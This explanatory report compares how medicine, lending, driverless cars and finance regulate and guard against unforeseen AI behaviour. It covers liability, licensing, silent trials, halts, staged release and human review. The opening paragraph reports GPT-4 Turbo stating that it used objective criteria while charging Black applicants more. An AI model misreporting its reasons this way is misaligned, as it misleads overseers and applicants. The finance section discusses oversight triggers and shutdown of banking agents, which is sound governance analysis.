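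Language models add another difficulty because they can write fluent explanations that have little to do with how they reached their answers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote that it used objective criteria, although it charged Black applicants more. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports the OCC's view that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain but does not change the bank's legal obligations. A bank that cannot find the real reasons for a model's answers should therefore use a model whose reasons it can find. This requirement is strict but workable, and Caruana's readable pneumonia model suggests that it need not reduce accuracy much.

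Fair-lending law forbids treating applicants differently because of race, whether a person or a program makes the decision. The law is less clear about a rule that looks neutral and wasn't meant to discriminate but leads to more refusals for one group. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and much emergent bias would fall under it. The Supreme Court accepted such claims in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing them from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which also covers car loans and credit cards. Borrowers could therefore have less protection against unintended discrimination on a car loan than on a mortgage.

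Some medical decision-support software is exempt from FDA review if, among other conditions, a professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Congress wrote this condition in 2016, when software that lacked a way to explain its recommendations usually gave no explanation. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any recommendation, including the unsafe surgical plans that Wijetunga and colleagues collected. A busy doctor may read the explanation and believe they have checked it.

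### A person who is responsible

Traffic laws were long based on the assumption that every car had a driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance instead. Texas already treated the owner of the driving system as the operator. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government aims to bring fully into force in 2027, makes an authorised company responsible for how the car drives and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for it.

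These laws show that legislators can correct this assumption quite easily when one company controls the whole system. It is harder in a hospital, where a developer made the general model, another company fine-tuned it, the hospital wrote the instructions and a doctor asked the question. If a harmful answer came from the combination of all four, each can plausibly blame the others.

In finance, regulators have tried to make people responsible by requiring oversight. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) proposed 12 practices in June 2026 in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The draft advised firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees", but the FSB dropped the idea from the final version, published on 15 October. It instead warned that agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, and called for clear triggers for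 when an agent must ask a person for approval (CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*). The FSB's work is not legally binding.

Triggers are necessary because nobody can check every action. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs a minute for each, one person working eight hours can check 480 of them, or 4.8%. But somebody has to choose the triggers in advance. A bank will think of large payments and new recipients. If an agent causes trouble through thousands of small, ordinary-looking payments, the reviewer might never see them but would still be formally responsible. Steptoe advises banks that naming a reviewer may achieve little unless that person has the information, authority and practical means to intervene.

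### Who must prove what, and who can stop the system

| Use | Before release in the US | Before release in the EU | Who can stop it in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device | The maker shows the FDA that the device is safe and effective, or equivalent to one already on sale; some software is exempt | For all but the lowest-risk software, an outside body checks the maker's evidence | The maker or hospital; the FDA can order a recall |
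| Loan model | No regulator approves it | From December 2027, the provider assesses it against the AI Act | The bank; supervisors and courts can order changes |
| Driverless car | The maker certifies that the car meets federal standards; some states also require a permit | An authority approves the type of vehicle | The company; a state can suspend its permit, and NHTSA can order a recall |

Of the three fields, medicine requires the most evidence before release, at least for software that the FDA reviews. Federal driving rules in the US require little evidence before release and rely on recalls. A company must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that its cars have a safety defect, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if the company disagrees. A recall obliges the company to provide a remedy, but the cars can usually stay on the road in the meantime. California's permits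 give it more power to restrict where cars drive, as its freeway ban on Waymo showed.

The UN is moving towards requiring carmakers to provide more proof of safety before release. Its Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves while a driver stays available. In January 2026 an expert group approved a draft regulation for driverless systems in general. It would require manufacturers to present a structured argument for safety, submit to audits and report on their cars in service. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a vote for June. Regulation 157 took seven months from adoption to legal force, so the new one would apply from early 2027 at the soonest. American carmakers would not need this approval at home, because the United States has never joined the UN's system of mutual vehicle approvals.

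The rules are least settled for banks. Sources told Reuters in October 2026 that three American regulators were asking banks how they limit and audit AI agents, and how they could shut them down (Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026)). A bank can switch off its own agent, but by then it may depend on that agent to process payments, so the OCC's examiners also consider whether the bank has a fallback.

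### Detailed rules, liability or licences

Most of the failures described so far were not very mysterious, which supports the case for detailed rules. Of nine driverless-car cases with reasonably clear causes, only two looked like surprises, and a rule that every software release must pass a test with stopped school buses would probably have caught one of those. Detailed rules also apply to every company alike, and compliance is easy to check. However, regulators tend to write them after an accident, and companies learn to pass the specified test. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* suggests that American regulators left generative AI out of their April guidance because it changes too fast for any fixed framework.

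A law can instead require an outcome, such as "do not injure people", and make the company pay when it fails, so that nobody has to predict the behaviour. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and lets injured people claim without proving negligence. But unless national law removes this defence, a maker can escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The defence seems to suit emergent behaviour well. It weakens once the first cases become known, because the knowledge that counts includes anything discovered while the maker still controls the product through updates.

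Courts that rely on negligence can hold a defendant liable for a foreseeable kind of injury even if nobody could have predicted how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an unguarded manhole in Edinburgh, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords accepted that nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but found the Post Office liable because burns from the lamp were foreseeable. By the same reasoning, a company might be liable for a car that hits a pedestrian even if the chain of events inside the software was new.

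Liability deters less well when victims cannot prove their case or the company cannot pay. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 million of harm. It is worth having, because it prevents an average loss of $5 million a year. But if victims can prove only a third of the harm, the company expects to pay $1.7 million a year without the precaution, so it saves money by not taking it. The same is true if the company has only $100 million, because it then expects to lose $1 million a year. Insurance can help with large losses, but American Banker cites a report that standard policies left significant gaps in cover while American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025.

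Under a licensing system, a company would have to keep showing that its product is safe enough, and would lose its licence if it could not. It would usually do this with a safety case, an argument in which evidence supports each claim. The National Academies give UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example and describe its safety cases as evolving. Licensing has an advantage for emergent behaviour because the regulator can act on what a system did without first proving why. Critics can object that the regulator depends on data and expertise that mostly belong to the company, and that large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than new ones. A licence also needs a definite product. California can license Waymo's cars, but a general language model has too many uses for anyone to license each one.

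Some experts think that existing law is enough. Harker (2026), who formerly led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have the tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The OCC takes a similar approach, which National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* describes as technology-neutral because examiners look at the risk of each application and do not treat AI as a separate category. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, have published their own questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The case for this view is good but incomplete. A bank that discriminates or loses its customers' money breaks the law whatever the cause, and a special AI law could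 soon be out of date.

But existing law protects people only if somebody enforces it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the three federal bank regulators to reverse policy changes that she believes weaken their examiners' powers, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Existing law also mostly applies after the harm has happened, and an applicant who gets a worse interest rate because of her name has no way of knowing that her name was the reason.

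The best choice probably differs between the three industries. Licensing suits driverless cars, because one company controls each fleet and records what every car does. It also suits medical software with a narrow purpose, and the FDA's change plans are already close to licensing. Required outcomes suit lending, provided that regulators measure the outcomes themselves rather than waiting for complaints. A bank supervisor with access to a lender's system could repeat Bowen and colleagues' test after every update, without understanding the model or guessing which group it would treat worse.

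## Which safeguards limit harm from behaviour not known in advance?

Some AI safeguards can limit harm from failures nobody predicted, much as a seat belt helps in a crash whatever caused it. They restrict where a system works, how far it can go or how many people it reaches. Each has gaps, and some create new hazards.

### Silent trials in hospitals

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on current patients but hides the predictions from the staff who treat them. It later compares the predictions with what happened to the patients. Anything that makes the model less accurate lowers its score, even if nobody suspected the cause.

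*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which have a blockage that will need surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on stored images. In a silent trial in 2020, its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and it labelled all 523 kidneys as blocked.

The team first suspected that the model did poorly because the new patients were younger than those in the training data. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEG before running the model, the AUC rose to about 0.85. After retraining, it was about 0.91 in a second silent trial, although the model still raised a false alarm for almost half of the unblocked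 kidneys.

Few doctors would have listed the file format as a hazard, so this is good evidence that silent trials can catch unforeseen failures. But the trials are usually too small to find rare failures. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run covering 1,052 admissions. By the 3/n rule, even if a run of that size produced no harmful errors, the true rate could be as high as one in 350.

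A silent trial also can't show how staff will react to the model, because they never see its answers. It can estimate how many alerts they would get (*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*). Hospitals still run silent trials in different ways, according to the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. Melissa McCradden, one of Kwong's co-authors, wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools (Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*).

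### Independent tests of driverless cars

A driverless car's software can also run in the background while a person drives, but other road users then react only to the person's driving. To test how the software behaves, engineers need traffic that responds to it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose two tests that an outsider can run without access to the car's code. One resembles a human driving test, with known situations at several levels of difficulty. The other puts the car in simulated traffic and makes dangerous behaviour by other drivers more common. To get back to a realistic crash rate, the researchers give each result a weight:

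weight = (probability in real traffic) / (probability in the test)

If another driver runs a red light in 1 of 10,000 encounters in real traffic but 1 of 10 in the test, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), by a team based mainly at the University of Michigan, reports the results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program. The software passed six of the driving test's 14 parts. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it had a collision in 79% of cases where the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. In about 3,500 simulated laps, it had an estimated three crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers gave the software the true positions of everything around it, so these crashes came from its decisions, not its vision. It might do worse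 with its own cameras.

The simulated traffic also revealed a fault that the researchers had not been looking for. When another car edged into a small roundabout, the software planned a new path and then got stuck, but only if the two cars were in particular positions. The software's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. The driving test could have missed this fault because it assumes that a car which passes one case will probably pass similar cases, and this car could have passed all the neighbouring ones.

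The traffic test can also miss situations that are harmless to people but confuse software. It makes manoeuvres more common based on estimates of how likely they are to make a human driver crash, so it would not do the same for a school bus with its lights flashing. The tests took place in simulated daylight and good weather, so they would not have shown what a car does at a flooded road.

The method has produced little evidence about commercial cars so far. In track tests with a dummy car and a dummy child, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving passed all ten cases. Even if the researchers had picked the cases at random, a car that fails a quarter of the time would pass all ten about once in 18 attempts. The results are also older than their date suggests, since *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) already described the same number of laps.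 Still, a regulator could use such a test to check a company's safety claims without relying on the company's data.

### Narrow domains and simple backups

A company can keep its system out of situations where the system has no good record, as Waymo did each time it withdrew from freeways. A bank can let an agent draft payments but not send them. Such limits protect against any fault that only the excluded situations would trigger.

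A car must then recognise when it is leaving its operating domain. The National Academies warn that it may rely on machine learning for this too, and so make mistakes. If one trip in 100 runs into dense fog and the car recognises 95% of these cases, one trip in 2,000 still continues in fog. The car should therefore also be cautious when uncertain, for example by slowing down when it can't identify an object ahead, so that its sensors have time to collect more data.

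Engineers can also add a simple backup controller that takes over when the main program approaches a set limit. The switch has to come while the backup can still prevent an accident. For a car approaching an obstacle, that means when the gap shrinks to

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the braking rate. At 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, d is about 39 metres. Engineers can check this rule mathematically, and it applies whatever the reason the main program has not braked.

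Some of the best evidence for backups comes from military aircraft. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have had a system that pulls the plane up if it is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, credits it with saving at least ten pilots. The system works the same way whether the pilot has fainted or is just distracted.

But a backup can cause harm if its sensors are wrong or its chosen action is unsafe. Boeing gave the 737 MAX an automatic system to push the nose down when it was too high. In 2018 and 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each plane triggered the system on two flights, and 346 people died. Braking can also be unsafe, since a stopped car can block an ambulance.

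Medicine has no simple controller that can take over a diagnosis, but hospitals can set limits on particular actions. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* (Truhn and Kather, 2026) proposes that software check the units and range of every number an agent enters into a medical calculator. This would stop a dose a thousand times too large, but not a plausible dose of the wrong drug.

### Trading halts and position limits

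During the flash crash of May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in a major share-index future for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to recover, according to the American regulators' joint report. The pause did not depend on identifying the programs responsible. However, many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes because the pause did not cover them.

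American exchanges now halt trading in individual shares after sharp moves, and in the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%. The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020. Trading resumed each time, but the index still ended 16 March down 12%, and nobody can tell how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

Halts can also backfire. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. A pause gives buyers time to return, so it works better against a brief panic than against a shared false belief, which will remain when trading resumes. It does nothing about tacit collusion,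 which need not involve any sudden price move.

Position limits cap how much a program can hold. If the cap is $50 million and the price falls by 20%, the firm loses at most $10 million on its holding, whatever caused the program to buy. In 2012 the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty program traded for 45 minutes, and regulators found that the firm had no adequate control to stop orders that exceeded its capital limits. The fault was ordinary, but a working limit would have helped just as much against emergent behaviour. It would help less against herding, since 200 firms could each stay under a $50 million cap and still sell $10 billion of shares together.

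### Releasing a system in stages

Gradual release limits how many people meet a fault at first. Suppose a company serves n users without any harm, and then expands to g times as many. By the 3/n rule, the next stage could still bring up to

(3/n) × gn = 3g

harmful events on average. A company that doubles its service at each stage therefore risks about six, and one that expands tenfold risks about 30, however large the first stage was. This assumes that the company notices every harmful event. If it hears of only one in ten, both figures are ten times as high.

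A developer can also gradually expand what a system is allowed to do. Truhn and Kather suggest that hospitals start with assistants that draft text, then connect them to patient records, and only later use agents that propose actions. They also want hospitals to track every version change so that they can reverse it. Restoring the old version is often quicker than finding the fault, provided that version still works with everything it connects to.

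### How much harm occurs before anyone acts?

After release, a company depends on reports. If harm occurs with probability h per use, a share r of harmful events leads to a report, and the company acts after k reports, then on average

harmful events before action = k / r

uses before action = k / (h × r)

Suppose harm occurs once in 100,000 uses, one harmful event in ten leads to a report, and the company acts after three reports. On average, 30 harmful events and three million uses would occur before the company acts, and there is about an 11% chance that more than 50 harmful events would occur. If half of the harmful events led to a report, the averages would fall to six events and 600,000 uses.

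A slower release does not change these averages, because the company still needs three reports. It helps with the delay between the third report and the fix. Waymo took 56 days from detecting the first school bus case to updating the last car. Here is what happens with a 30-day delay:

| Uses per day | Share reported | Days until third report | Harm before third report | Harm during the delay | Total |
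|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 3 | 30 | 300 | 330 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.6 | 6 | 300 | 306 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 6 | 6 | 30 | 36 |

For a product with a million uses a day, better reporting does little to limit harm unless the company can also react faster. Being able to switch a feature off immediately may help more than a better complaints form.

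Somebody also has to combine the reports from different hospitals. If 100 hospitals use the same model equally often and each waits for three reports of its own, the first hospital to act will do so, on average, after nearly 40 reports and almost 400 harmful events across the group. Waiting for fewer reports would be quicker but would cause more false alarms, because patients also deteriorate for reasons unrelated to the model.

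Many hospitals say they monitor their models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those hospitals, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them, and 58% did so for all or most. Another 18% answered "don't know".

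These figures probably overstate how much hospitals monitor their models. They come from a survey that about half of the hospitals answered, usually through the chief information officer, and a single check after installation may have counted as monitoring. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey and found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A hospital that doesn't know who developed a model will struggle to report a fault to the developer, even where the law requires somebody to monitor the model.

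### Using more than one model

If a hospital group uses two models, each for half of its patients, a blind spot in one affects only that half, rather than every patient as it would if the group used one model everywhere. Average harm may not fall, because the group is also more likely to have at least one flawed model, but the worst case becomes less likely. Staff can also compare results between the two halves, which may reveal a fault that neither model's results would show alone.

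This works only if the models fail in different ways, and language models often share their errors. It also costs more because, as Xing and Lin point out, duplicate systems and frequent checks use extra computing power and energy. They suggest adding checks when the risk is high and reducing them when it is low. That saves money but depends on recognising the risk, which is difficult when the behaviour is new.

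### Can a person catch the mistakes?

Human review seems the most general safeguard, because a person may recognise a wrong answer without being told what to look for. But people get used to agreeing with a system that is usually right. Truhn and Kather cite an experiment on this by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Automation bias in mammography*.

In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of cancer risk, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

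| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. At these rates, if a model gave wrong suggestions in 5% of cases, about 4% of all cases would still be wrong after review by an inexperienced radiologist. The radiologists also rejected nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions, so review added errors as well as removing some.

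The experiment was small, with only five radiologists in the most experienced group, and a wrong rating is not always a missed cancer. The AI's suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a good commercial product. This may have made the radiologists more suspicious than usual, in which case over-trust would be worse in a real clinic. But radiologists in the Swedish screening trial found more cancers with AI, so people and AI can work well together when the AI is good. The experiment is still a reason for caution about relying on people to catch the AI's mistakes.

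A hospital could test how well staff notice a model's errors by mixing old cases with deliberately wrong suggestions into their work and counting how many they catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Counting how often staff agree with the model can't measure this because, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes, frequent agreement may mean that staff trust the model too much.

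Reviewers also have the least time per case when a shared fault produces many cases at once, as Waymo's remote staff found in San Francisco. Twenty reviewers handling 200 cases an hour have six minutes for each. If a fault raises the number to 2,000, they have 36 seconds for each, and these are the cases least familiar to them. A company that relies on human review therefore needs spare staff, or a rule that stops new work when the queue gets too long.

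### What can be undone?

The monitoring example lets about 30 harmful events happen before anyone acts. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether somebody can put them right.

| Event | What people can undo | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | An exchange can cancel an obvious error | Losses elsewhere from selling in a panic |
| Loan decision | A bank can reconsider, or refund interest | The loss of a house that went to another buyer |
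| Collision | A company can repair a car and pay compensation | A death or permanent injury |
| Treatment | A doctor can stop a drug | An operation, or months lost to a missed cancer |

After the flash crash, American exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash. Because some trades can be cancelled, trading firms can release new programs with less evidence than a carmaker needs, but their limits and halts must be automatic from the first day because the damage happens within minutes. A loan decision is partly reversible, but only if the bank finds the people it treated wrongly. Lenders should therefore keep good records and repeat their tests for bias, which matters more than running a long trial before release.

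Driving systems that could cause collisions and AI systems used in many treatments need much more evidence before deployment, but regulators do not always get it. Researchers found that only three of the 1,357 AI medical devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025 had undergone an evaluation of clinical effectiveness (HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026)). Some of these devices do low-risk jobs, for which a large trial would be excessive. A program that schedules scans needs less evidence than one that decides which patients get them.

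Waiting for evidence before introducing AI support can also harm patients. If the software helps as much as it did in the Swedish trial, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 140 fewer cancers for each year it waited, although doctors would find some of them later and others might never have caused harm. A health service could introduce the software in a random half of its clinics first. Some women would benefit immediately, and comparing the two groups of clinics could reveal harm that nobody had thought to look for.
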